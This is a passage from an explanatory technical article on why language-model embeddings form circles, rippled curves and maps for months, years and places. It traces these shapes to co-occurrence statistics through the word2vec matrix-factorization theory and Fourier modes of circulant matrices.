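# Why circular and manifold-shaped features emerge from data statistics

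## Circles, curves and maps inside language models

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation more likely. For every word it processes, the model holds a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In the past few years, researchers have looked at where families of words sit in that space and have repeatedly found familiar shapes. The twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order. The years of the twentieth century follow a long curve. A simple formula converts the positions of city names into latitudes and longitudes accurately enough to draw a recognisable map of the world.

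Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them mathematical, for how these shapes arise without anyone designing them. A little geometry is enough to follow the explanations.

### Words as points in space

A language model represents each word as a *vector*, or list of numbers, called its *embedding*. (Strictly, models work on *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones.) Older systems from the early 2010s, such as word2vec and GloVe, use *static* embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. In a *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, the static vector is only a starting value. Each layer of the transformer updates it with information from the surrounding text, so "May" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about spring and in one about a prime minister. The vector that each token carries from layer to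 layer is the *residual stream*. In Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, it is between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers long.

Two dimensions are enough to explain the tools. Suppose a model gave three years these invented vectors:

1950 = (−2, 1), 1960 = (0, −2), 1970 = (2, 1)

To get the *inner product* of two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. For 1950 and 1970 that is (−2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = −3. The inner product is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point apart. The inner products of all the pairs make up the *Gram matrix*:

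| | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5 | −2 | −3 |
| 1960 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 1970 | −3 | −2 | 5 |

Rotating the whole picture changes the coordinates but not the table. One can also redraw the three points from the table alone, up to a rotation or a mirror image. A theory that predicts the Gram matrix of a set of words therefore also predicts the shape they form.

A *principal component* is a direction along which a set of points varies most. The points for the three years average to zero, and their squared distances from zero add up to 8 along the horizontal axis and 6 along the vertical. The sum for any slanted direction falls between these, so the horizontal axis is the first principal component and the vertical axis is the second. With thousands of dimensions, researchers compute the leading components, plot the points on two or three of them and leave out the rest. The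 plot can therefore look neater than the full arrangement of points.

A *linear probe* is a formula that multiplies each entry of a vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The researcher picks the weights and the constant that best reproduce some known quantity. Here the formula "1960 plus five times the first entry" gives all three years exactly, even though the three points form a V. A successful linear probe shows that the quantity grows steadily in some direction, but the points may still bend in other directions. The toy probe also has three adjustable numbers for three examples, so it could have fitted any dates. Real probes need testing on words that were not used in the fitting. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than always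 guessing the average.

"The months lie on a circle" means that the model's vector space contains a plane on which the projections of the twelve month vectors form a closed loop in calendar order, with December next to January. In the ideal case, month m projects to (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)). The inner product of the projections of months m and n is then cos(2π(m − n)/12), which depends only on how many months separate them. The definition does not restrict the vectors' components outside the plane.

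### The circles of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, reported circular features in language models in May 2024. At the time, many researchers assumed that a model stores each *feature*, meaning each property of the input that its vectors record, along one straight direction. Engels and colleagues asked whether some features need more than one dimension. They called a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into independent parts or into alternatives that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, because they would then be two separate features. Breeds of dog would also be reducible if each had its own direction and only one was active at a time.

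They searched for such features with *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that point roughly the same way, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the days of the week formed a ring in one group, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. Days and months also formed rings in Mistral 7B, a larger open model from 2023. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the feature was present. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the team's combined score for irreducibility. The team found few other interpretable groups and said they did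 not know why.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles, since a shape in a plot may play no part in the computation. They gave models calendar sums such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 of them correctly. The researchers then replaced a day's position on the circle with that of another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In the early layers, this moved the model's answer towards the answer for the other day almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation did. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, about what random guessing would give.

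It is less clear whether the ring continues between the days. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" shift a little towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign of continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the weekday circle with clock times and found the same drift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases like "very rainy" moved the points about as far as the clock times did. Pushing a day's vector halfway to its neighbour along the ring changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. In ordinary web text the weekday vectors scatter widely, mostly because the context shifts all seven days together. With that common shift removed, they form seven clusters with empty space between them. The days remain in calendar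 order, so the weekday "circle" is best pictured as seven points in a ring. Days are discrete, and the same test might give a different result for a continuous concept such as colour.

### The curve of years

Years do not repeat in a cycle, and two dimensions do not fully capture the shape their vectors form. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the GPT-2-small vectors for 1900 to 1999 in three dimensions and found a single open curve that weaves through the space. To check the order, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured its distance from 1900 along the links. The resulting order matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The weekday and month rings of Mistral 7B also rise and dip out of the plane when plotted in three dimensions. In a commercial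 OpenAI text-embedding model, Modell and colleagues found loops for colour names, in the order of the colour wheel, and for the dates of the year. A *representation manifold* is a smooth curve or surface of this kind, on which a model's vectors for one family of concepts lie.

Representations of quantities other than years also bend. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text to decide when to break it. A linear probe recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average vectors for counts 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95% of their variation. This is the same bending as the V in the toy example, on a larger scale. Gurnee and colleagues call the manifold "rippled",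 which also describes the curve for years.

### The map and the timeline

Maps were the first of these findings in large models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (October 2023), Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. They also used sets of places in the United States and New York City, songs, films and books, and newspaper headlines. They fed each name to Llama-2 and Pythia models, took the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted linear probes for coordinates or dates. On names the probes had not seen, the largest Llama-2 model reached an R² of 0.91 for world places and 0.84 for year of death, but only 0.36 for New York City, whose set is full of obscure buildings. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly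 better, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the model stores space and time linearly.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection to their own finding, that the model might record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then assign each direction its country's latitude, and the map would come from the probe rather than the model. To test this, they left whole countries out when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe placed the left-out countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a real map. They also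 found single neurons that track place or date. Setting one such neuron to different values changed the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) strengthened this objection by running the same probes on static word vectors, which involve no transformer, and getting an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates. Llama-2-7B reaches 0.88 on both latitude and longitude, but a predictor that gave every place the average position of its true country would score 0.96. Within countries, the model's predictions correlate with true latitude at only 0.35. The correlation rose to 0.55 when Barenholtz removed everything that identifies the country and fitted a new probe to what was left. The model's map is therefore coarse, with some detail within countries, and ordinary word statistics account for a good part of it. As Barenholtz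 notes, Louwerse and Zwaan had already recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrence in 2009.

The straight timeline and the rippled curve are also compatible. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), Modell returned to the songs, books and films that Gurnee and Tegmark had studied. Gurnee and Tegmark had fitted one formula for the date. Modell looked for several different functions of the date that a linear formula can read, and found that the release dates from 1950 to 2020 trace a curve in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B.

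Researchers have found other shapes for other concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite, for example, straight directions for sentiment, grammatical number and truthfulness, and spirals for the numbers in two-digit sums and for the periodic table. They add that such a claim means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the data.

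### Four candidate explanations

Most of the models in these experiments had learned only to predict text. They had no direct access to the cycle of the calendar or the surface of the Earth, and could in principle have represented the months in any arrangement. Why, then, do their representations form circles and maps?

One explanation is symmetry in word statistics. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. They prove that word vectors that reproduce this kind of pattern must form a loop if the concept is cyclic and a rippled curve if it has two ends, and that a linear probe can recover positions from these vectors.

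Another possible explanation is that the circle comes from a hidden continuous variable, the time of year. It affects many words besides the names of the months, such as "snow" and "harvest", and all these words together could determine the months' positions. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the circle remained in word vectors of moderate dimension.

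Compression could also explain circular features. A model has to store more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. If features that tend to occur together are placed near each other, the interference becomes harmless or even useful. This would put neighbouring months side by side on a ring.

The last explanation is that circles are useful for some computations. Adding four months to November, for example, means wrapping around the end of the year, which is convenient to do with positions on a circle. Small networks trained only on such wrap-around sums do develop circles.

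These answers are compatible. The statistics of text might produce a ring that a model then uses for calendar arithmetic. The results of Engels and colleagues are consistent with this but don't prove it. GPT-2-small has the rings but can't do the arithmetic, while Mistral 7B has them and uses them for it.

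## How word embeddings come to hold the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix

The explanations from symmetry and from hidden variables both rely on a result about word2vec, the static embedding method that Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. One can compute its word vectors to a good approximation, without training, from a table of how often words occur near each other. We can therefore look in that table for the reason the months form a circle.

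### Real pairs and random pairs

The word2vec program slides a window along a text and pairs the word in the middle with each of its neighbours. For every real pair, it also makes *k* fake ones by combining the middle word with words drawn at random from the corpus. Each word has two vectors, *w* for its appearances in the middle and *c* for its appearances as a neighbour. The model's estimate that a pair is real is

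σ(w·c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

which is near 1 when the inner product is large, near 0 when it is very negative, and 0.5 when it is zero. Training adjusts the vectors to raise this number for real pairs and lower it for fake ones.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which inner products are best for this task. Take one pair of words that appears *A* times among the real pairs and *B* times among the fakes, and write *x* for the inner product of their vectors. Training maximises a sum to which this pair contributes

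A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x)

The derivative with respect to *x* is A σ(−x) − B σ(x), which is zero when σ(x)/σ(−x) = A/B. The left side simplifies to e^x, so the best inner product is log(A/B). Because the random draws follow word frequencies, *B* is *k* times the number of times the two words would meet by chance. The best inner product is therefore

x = log(times the words meet ÷ times they would meet by chance) − log k

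The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words, which linguists had used for decades to measure association. Suppose two words would co-occur 100 times by chance but actually co-occur 300 times. With one fake pair per real pair, the best inner product is log 3, or 1.10. With five fakes per real pair, there are 500 fakes against 300 real pairs, and the best value is log 0.6, or −0.51. Changing *k* shifts every entry in the table by the same amount.

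The derivation assumes that every inner product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires vectors with a very large number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's test on English Wikipedia had 189,533 words, giving almost 36 billion pairs, while vectors of 1,000 dimensions supply only about 380 million adjustable numbers. Their trained models were between 6% and 39% away from the best possible value of the objective, depending on *k* and the dimension. When the vectors cannot fit every pair, the objective penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones. Levy and Goldberg called this *weighted matrix factorization*, which means finding low-dimensional vectors whose inner products reproduce a large table as well as possible, with some entries counting more than others. They did not establish which vectors this factorization produces, or in what order training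 finds them.

Building the PMI table and computing its closest low-dimensional approximation is a poor way to get the same vectors. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of log 0, which is minus infinity, and pairs that very rarely occur together have large negative values that take up most of the approximation's capacity. The usual fix is to replace every negative value with zero, which gives *positive PMI*. Levy and Goldberg factorized a shifted version of it and got vectors that did better than word2vec on word similarity but worse on analogies.

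### The eigenvectors of a table

The solution to the compromise uses eigenvectors, which a table of four words is enough to explain. Positive scores mean that two words occur together more often than chance, and negative scores mean less often:

| | guitar | drums | flour | oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guitar | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| drums | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| flour | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
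| oven | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The list (1, 1, −1, −1) assigns one number to each word. Multiplying the table by this list gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 for "guitar" and (3, 3, −3, −3) overall, which is 3 times the original list. If multiplying by the table only rescales a list, that list is an *eigenvector* of the table, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) is another eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1. The lists (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have eigenvalue 0, because "guitar" and "drums" have identical rows in the table, as do "flour" and "oven". An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is a *mode* of the table, and here the mode with the largest eigenvalue separates music from baking.

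In 2020, Jaffe, Kluger and colleagues connected such modes with word2vec training in *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec*. They studied an older form of the objective, which has no random pairs, and mostly considered the case of a single number per word. If these numbers are small, a short polynomial closely approximates the exponentials in the objective. The maximum then lies close to the leading eigenvector of the co-occurrence table with a constant subtracted from every entry. They also proved that the best numbers cannot grow very large, although the bound is looser than the approximation strictly needs. When they ran both methods on 200 points scattered around a noisy circle, the full word2vec solution had a correlation of 0.98 with the eigenvector. They left open whether the part of word2vec that the polynomial misses is useful.

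### The approximated loss and the matrix M*

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, applied the same kind of approximation to the version with random pairs and solved it completely, including the course of training. They minimised a *loss*, the objective with its sign reversed. A real pair with inner product *x* has a loss of log(1 + e^(−x)), which is close to log 2 − x/2 + x²/8 when *x* is near zero. Dropping the constant and doubling the rest, which does not move the minimum, gives x²/4 − x. The same steps give x²/4 + x for a fake pair.

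These are two parabolas. The one for real pairs has its lowest point at 2 and the one for fake pairs at −2. If a pair of words makes up a share *A* of the real pairs and a share *B* of the fake ones, the two parabolas add up to

(A + B)/4 × (x − M*)² + a constant, where M* = (A − B) / (½(A + B))

The best inner product for the pair is therefore M*, the average of 2 and −2 weighted by how often the pair is real and how often it is fake. In terms of the corpus, *A* is P_ij, the probability that a randomly chosen real pair consists of words *i* and *j*. *B* is P_i P_j, the probability if the words were independent. Putting these values for all pairs of words in a table gives the *co-occurrence matrix M\**. M* takes over the role that PMI has in the exact loss, and the two are nearly equal for weak associations:

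| Times the words meet, relative to chance | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| never | −2 | −∞ |
| 0.6 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 4.61 |

PMI equals M* + M*³/12 plus smaller terms, so the two are nearly equal unless the words are strongly associated. As the association grows, M* levels off at 2. This distorts strong associations, since a pair that co-occurs 100 times more often than chance scores only slightly higher than one that co-occurs 10 times more often. But M* also avoids the infinite values that interfere with factorizing PMI.

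The factor A + B makes frequent pairs count more, as in Levy and Goldberg's weighted problem, and nobody has a general formula for the solution of such problems. Karkada and colleagues cancelled the factor by giving each pair a weight of 1/(A + B). They also used one vector per word instead of two. The total loss then depends only on the sum of the squared differences between the vectors' Gram matrix and M*. A standard theorem, named after Eckart, Young and Mirsky, says that the best approximation in *d* dimensions keeps the *d* modes with the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest. Up to a rotation, the word vectors are

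coordinate μ of word i = (entry i of eigenvector μ) × √(eigenvalue μ)

where the squares of each eigenvector's entries add up to 1. The principal components of the embeddings are therefore the strongest modes of the co-occurrence matrix.

The four-word table is an M* matrix in which related words meet three times as often as chance and unrelated words 0.6 times as often. The scaled eigenvectors are (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, ½, ½, ½), and multiplying them by √3 and 1 gives

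guitar, drums = (0.87, 0.5)
flour, oven = (−0.87, 0.5)

The inner product of "guitar" and "drums" is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and that of "guitar" and "flour" is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, as in the table. If the vectors had only one dimension, they would keep the first coordinate and lose the second. Every inner product would be wrong by 0.25, but the two groups would still be separated.

The same formula gives the positions of the months. If the embeddings have enough dimensions and M* has no negative eigenvalues, the Gram matrix of the months is the part of M* that holds their scores with one another, and symmetry in those scores makes its eigenvectors sine and cosine waves. With fewer dimensions, the embeddings keep only the strongest modes of the whole vocabulary, so the months' arrangement also depends on how they co-occur with other words.

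### One mode after another

The formula describes the end of training. Karkada and colleagues also derived the path to it, under the assumption that the vectors start out very small. Let the strength of a mode be the sum of the squares of all the words' coordinates along it. If a mode has eigenvalue λ and starts with strength s₀, its strength at time *t* is

s(t) = s₀ λ e^(λt) / (λ + s₀(e^(λt) − 1))

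The strength follows an S-shaped curve. It grows exponentially at first, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue λ, and levels off when it reaches λ. It gets halfway there at about t = (1/λ) ln(λ/s₀). Because λ is in the exponent, even a modestly larger eigenvalue makes the strength rise much earlier.

In the four-word example with a starting strength of 0.0001, the mode that separates music from baking reaches half its final strength at t = 3.4. At that point, the mode in which all four words share the same value has reached only 0.3% of its final strength, and it doesn't reach half until t = 9.2. For a while, then, the vectors effectively have one dimension. With a real vocabulary, the loss falls in a series of steps, and each step adds a dimension to the space that the words occupy. Stopping the training early has the same effect as giving the vectors fewer dimensions.

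This formula assumes that the vectors already point along the eigenvectors. Real training starts from random numbers, but Karkada and colleagues argue that this makes little difference when the numbers are small, because the vectors turn towards the strongest eigenvectors while they are still tiny and grow afterwards. Their argument drops terms that shrink with the starting size. They think it could be made into a full proof but have not done so. In their experiments on Wikipedia, the modes of the approximated model grew as predicted even with ordinary training in small batches and with larger starting values.

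### Comparison with real word2vec

To see how much the approximations cost, Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and their simplified model on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. They also computed vectors directly from the tables, without training. They scored the vectors on Google's analogy test, which has items such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", and on MEN, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity:

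| Method | Analogies correct | Correlation with human rankings (MEN) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| M*, factorized directly | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Positive PMI, factorized directly | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| PMI, factorized directly | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The methods score about the same on the similarity rankings, except for raw PMI, which does badly on everything. Their scores differ more on the analogies, where M* comes within two points of word2vec. The individual components also match. In both word2vec and the simplified model, the leading components correspond to the topics of biography, government and geography, and a component of military words is eleventh in one and tenth in the other. By the hundredth component, neither has a recognisable topic. These results also partly answer the question that Jaffe and colleagues left open, because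 the part of word2vec that the approximation misses seems to add little, at least on these tests.

The comparison somewhat favours the theory. Karkada and colleagues ran word2vec with one fake pair per real pair to match their own model, while word2vec's inventors recommended about five for large corpora. The models were also small, and they did not test GloVe. Still, directly factorizing PMI is by far the worst method in the table, even though PMI is the exact optimum of the word2vec loss. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the loss being so wide and shallow around its optimum that training with few dimensions stops far away. Approximating the loss first and then limiting the dimensions gives a better prediction than finding the exact optimum and then truncating it.

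A single mode need not correspond to a concept that people would pick out. Karkada and colleagues subtracted the vectors of verb pairs such as "went" and "going" and found that the common difference was spread over a handful of modes, many of them related to history or change over time. As training added modes, the common part of the difference became easier to distinguish from the variation between verb pairs, then harder, because the weak modes mostly added noise.

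### Where the solution is approximate

The result depends on the polynomial loss, equal weighting of pairs, small starting vectors, and training in infinitely small steps on the whole corpus at once. Karkada and colleagues regard the small starting vectors and infinitely small steps as simplifying assumptions that further work could relax. The polynomial loss and equal weighting change the algorithm itself, and are justified by the close match with word2vec. Equal weighting lets the model learn the modes separately, one after another. In real word2vec the modes mix a little during training, although the usual settings, such as discarding many occurrences of very common words, bring its weighting closer to equal.

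With one vector per word, a word's inner product with itself cannot be negative, so the model cannot match the negative score in M* of a word that rarely occurs near itself. More generally, the inner products form a Gram matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the model can never learn a mode of M* that has one. In the 10,000-word Wikipedia table, only 4,795 eigenvalues of M* were zero or positive. This limit does not matter to the simplified model with 200 dimensions, because M* has far more than 200 positive modes.

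Real word2vec has separate word and context vectors, which can point in opposite directions and so can represent negative modes. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues worked out that the word vectors then hold the modes with the largest eigenvalues in absolute size, and each coordinate uses the square root of that absolute size. With unlimited dimensions, the word vectors' Gram matrix therefore reproduces M* with every negative eigenvalue made positive, rather than M* itself. This also requires training to start with context vectors that are a rotated copy of the word vectors. Otherwise, the loss determines the word vectors only up to stretching and shearing. Karkada and colleagues still used the simpler M* for their predictions about months and years. They say this is why the predictions get the relative sizes of the modes right but usually miss the overall scale.

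Later theory has refined the idea that modes appear one at a time. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026) solved the training of a model equivalent to factorizing a table with two separate sets of vectors, starting from random directions. It confirmed that the directions first line up with those of the table while the loss stays the same, and that the strengths then start to grow, from the largest down. But when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the size of the table, the table has so many modes of similar strength that the steps blur together. At any moment the model has learned the modes above a certain strength, and this threshold falls smoothly over time.

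The Wikipedia matrix probably shows both kinds of behaviour. Karkada and colleagues found in 2026 that most of its eigenvalues cluster near zero but many lie well outside this cluster, and they interpret these outliers as the ones that carry meaning. The outliers could appear in separate steps and the cluster in a smooth sweep. Martin and colleagues' theorem does not establish whether this happens, because it assumes that the strengths it covers stay away from zero.

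Whether the strongest modes are learned first also depends on the loss. In a simplified model of next-word prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a weighted loss under which all the modes grow at the same time.

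## Translation symmetry in word statistics as the source of Fourier modes

Symmetry in the months' scores makes the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix M* sine and cosine waves. Karkada and colleagues explain why in their 2026 ICML paper, *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations*. Their argument starts from pairs of months at equal intervals. For example, March goes with April about as strongly as October goes with November.

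### The assumption

Give each word in a family a position x on some underlying scale. The months sit at twelve equal steps around a ring, and the years at equal steps along a line. Karkada and colleagues assume that a single function C, the *kernel*, gives the score of every pair:

M*(i, j) = C(distance between x_i and x_j)

This property is called *translation symmetry*, because moving both words along the scale by the same amount leaves their score unchanged. On the ring, distance is measured the shorter way round, so December and January are one step apart. The kernel can have any shape. The assumption covers only how the months score with one another, not seasons, temperatures or the lengths of months.

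The theory requires the embeddings to have at least as many dimensions as M* has nonzero eigenvalues. Its simplest version also requires M* to have no negative eigenvalues, but for real text M* does have them. The full proof instead assumes that the part of M* built from its positive eigenvalues and the part built from its negative ones each have translation symmetry.

### From shifted rows to waves

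Suppose a month's association with itself is 1 and halves with each step around the year. January's row in the table, rounded, is

1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063, 0.031, 0.016, 0.031, 0.063, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5

February's row is January's moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapped round to the front, and each later month's row is shifted one place further. A table like this is *circulant*. Karkada and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that the embeddings for a family of this kind consist of *Fourier modes*, which are sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles around the ring. The number of cycles is the *wavenumber* k.

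The proof is short. Give each month m the value v(m) = cos(2πkm/12), and multiply the table by this list. The result for month n is a sum over all the months, each month's value multiplied by its association with n. Group the months by their distance from n. The month d steps earlier and the month d steps later have the same association with n, namely C(d), and a standard trigonometric identity gives the sum of their values:

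v(n + d) + v(n − d) = 2 cos(2πkd/12) × v(n)

So each pair contributes v(n) times a number that depends on d and k but not on n. The month itself and the month opposite it on the ring have no partner, but their contributions are multiples of v(n) too. The whole sum is therefore v(n) times

λ(k) = C(0) + 2C(1) cos(2πk/12) + 2C(2) cos(2πk·2/12) + … + 2C(5) cos(2πk·5/12) + C(6) cos(πk)

Because every row has the same weights, this factor is the same for all twelve months. Multiplying by the table therefore only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ(k). The sine wave with the same k satisfies the same identity and has the same eigenvalue. One constant list (k = 0), five pairs of waves (k = 1 to 5) and one list that alternates between 1 and −1 (k = 6) make up a full set of twelve eigenvectors for the twelve-word table.

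The embedding formula from the word2vec theory multiplies each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. For k from 1 to 5, this puts month m at

√(λ(k)/6) × (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12))

With k = 1, the months go once around a circle in calendar order. The curve is a circle rather than an ellipse because the sine and cosine have the same eigenvalue, and so the same amplitude. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the points, which removes the constant mode and leaves the others unchanged, since each sums to zero over the year.

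Proposition 1 holds for any number of equally spaced words and for scales with several dimensions. On a two-dimensional scale, the modes are plane waves, whose crests form parallel lines.

### The months worked through

The table below lists the eigenvalues for the halving kernel. The shares are of the variance that remains after centring.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of modes | Share of variance | Radius of the circle |
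|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | 1 | removed by centring | – |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 44% | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 22% | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 13% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2 | 9% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% | – |

The slow waves come first because neighbouring months have the strongest associations. Neighbours have nearly equal values in a wave with one cycle per year, so their large contributions add up, whereas in the alternating list they have opposite signs and their contributions cancel.

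This order, and the familiar circle it produces, require a kernel that falls off with distance as well as the symmetry. Suppose writers often contrasted opposite seasons, so that months half a year apart had an association of 0.6 instead of 0.016. The table would still be circulant and its eigenvectors would still be waves, but the eigenvalue for one cycle per year would fall to 1.40 and the one for two cycles would rise to 1.57. The first two principal components would then show a ring that the year goes round twice, with January on top of July.

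Real text gives numbers close to those of the invented kernel. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports the eigenvalues of the months' table for text8, a standard extract of 17 million words from English Wikipedia. The two modes with one cycle per year have eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the two with two cycles have 0.88 and 0.76. The pairs are in the predicted order, but the two eigenvalues in each pair should be equal. These values make the ring an oval, about 17% longer in one direction than in the other. The occurrences of "may" had to be filtered, because the word is usually a verb and so appears about six times as often as the other months. Only 3,129 of its 19,115 occurrences met a criterion for the month, such as having a number next to it.

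### Ripples as higher harmonics

In the example, more than half of the variance lies outside the plane of the first circle. The third principal component is a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which bends the ring into a saddle. If the wave peaks in January and July, for example, it is lowest in April and October. Karkada and colleagues call the saddles in their three-dimensional plots "calendar Pringles", after the curved crisps. Modell and colleagues had already seen the same rise and dip in the month ring of Mistral 7B.

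The higher waves are there because a single circle can't reproduce the association between months. The inner product of two points on a circle is a cosine of the angle between them, which changes very little near its peak. The association between months drops quickly with the first step away from a month, and reproducing such a sharp peak takes several waves of increasing frequency. The higher-frequency waves are called *harmonics*, and a "rippled" manifold is a loop or a line with its harmonics included.

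Corollary 2 gives their exact sizes for a kernel that falls by the same factor q with each step. It counts every way round the ring, since a mention of January near one of April could refer to the January before it or the one after, or to one a year further away. For L words on the ring,

λ(k) = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πk/L) + q²)

and the amplitude of a wave is the square root of its eigenvalue, apart from a constant factor. With q = ½ and L = 12, the eigenvalues for k = 0 to 6 are 3, 1.95, 1, 0.6, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.33, almost the same as in the table, which counted only the shorter way round. The formula has two useful consequences. For any q between 0 and 1 the eigenvalue falls as k rises, so an exponential kernel always puts the slowest waves in the leading components. And for twelve words the second circle's radius is always more than half of the first one's, however slowly the association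 fades. The ripples would be there even if the months were associated over very long intervals.

When the words are packed closely on a ring of length 2, the amplitude approaches √(2σ/(1 + σ²κ²)), where σ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) and κ is π times the number of cycles around the ring. At high frequencies, the amplitude is inversely proportional to the frequency.

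The exponential fits the statistics of real months well, except for a month's association with itself. This exception matters little, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry of a table adds that number to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

Plotting two components against each other gives a *Lissajous curve*, the path of a point that swings horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. Two waves with one cycle per year, a quarter-cycle apart, trace the circle. A wave with one cycle per year and a wave with two trace a figure of eight or an arch, depending on their relative phase. To test this with more points than twelve months provide, Karkada and colleagues turned phrases such as "January 1" into single words, so that all 365 dates had their own vectors. Plotting pairs of components from the Wikipedia statistics gave the Lissajous curves that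 Corollary 2 predicts.

### An earlier result about items on a ring

The link between rings and Fourier modes in neural networks is older than this work. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies how a small network learns facts about items, such as that a canary can fly. The network has two layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. It learns the modes of the correlations between items and properties one after another, strongest first, along the same S-shaped curves as in the word2vec theory.

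They then asked what the network would learn from items with various kinds of structure. They drew random properties for items on a graph so that nearby items tended to share them. When the graph was a ring, the table of correlations between items was circulant, and the network learned Fourier modes from the lowest frequency to the highest, so it learned broad distinctions around the ring before finer ones.

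Saxe and colleagues simulated a ring of 20 items, each linked to its two neighbours. With their settings, the covariance between two items is proportional to a sum over every way round the ring from one to the other, where each step multiplies a path's contribution by 0.7. This is the kernel of Corollary 2 with q = 0.7. For grids, where the rows of the covariance matrix are not exact shifted copies of one another, they noted that Fourier modes are only approximate eigenvectors and that the approximation improves as the grid grows. They mentioned cities on the globe as an example of such items but did not examine text. Karkada and colleagues found the same kind of structure in the statistics of real language, compared the predicted shapes with those in language models, and gave an exact solution for a line with ends.

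### A line with two ends

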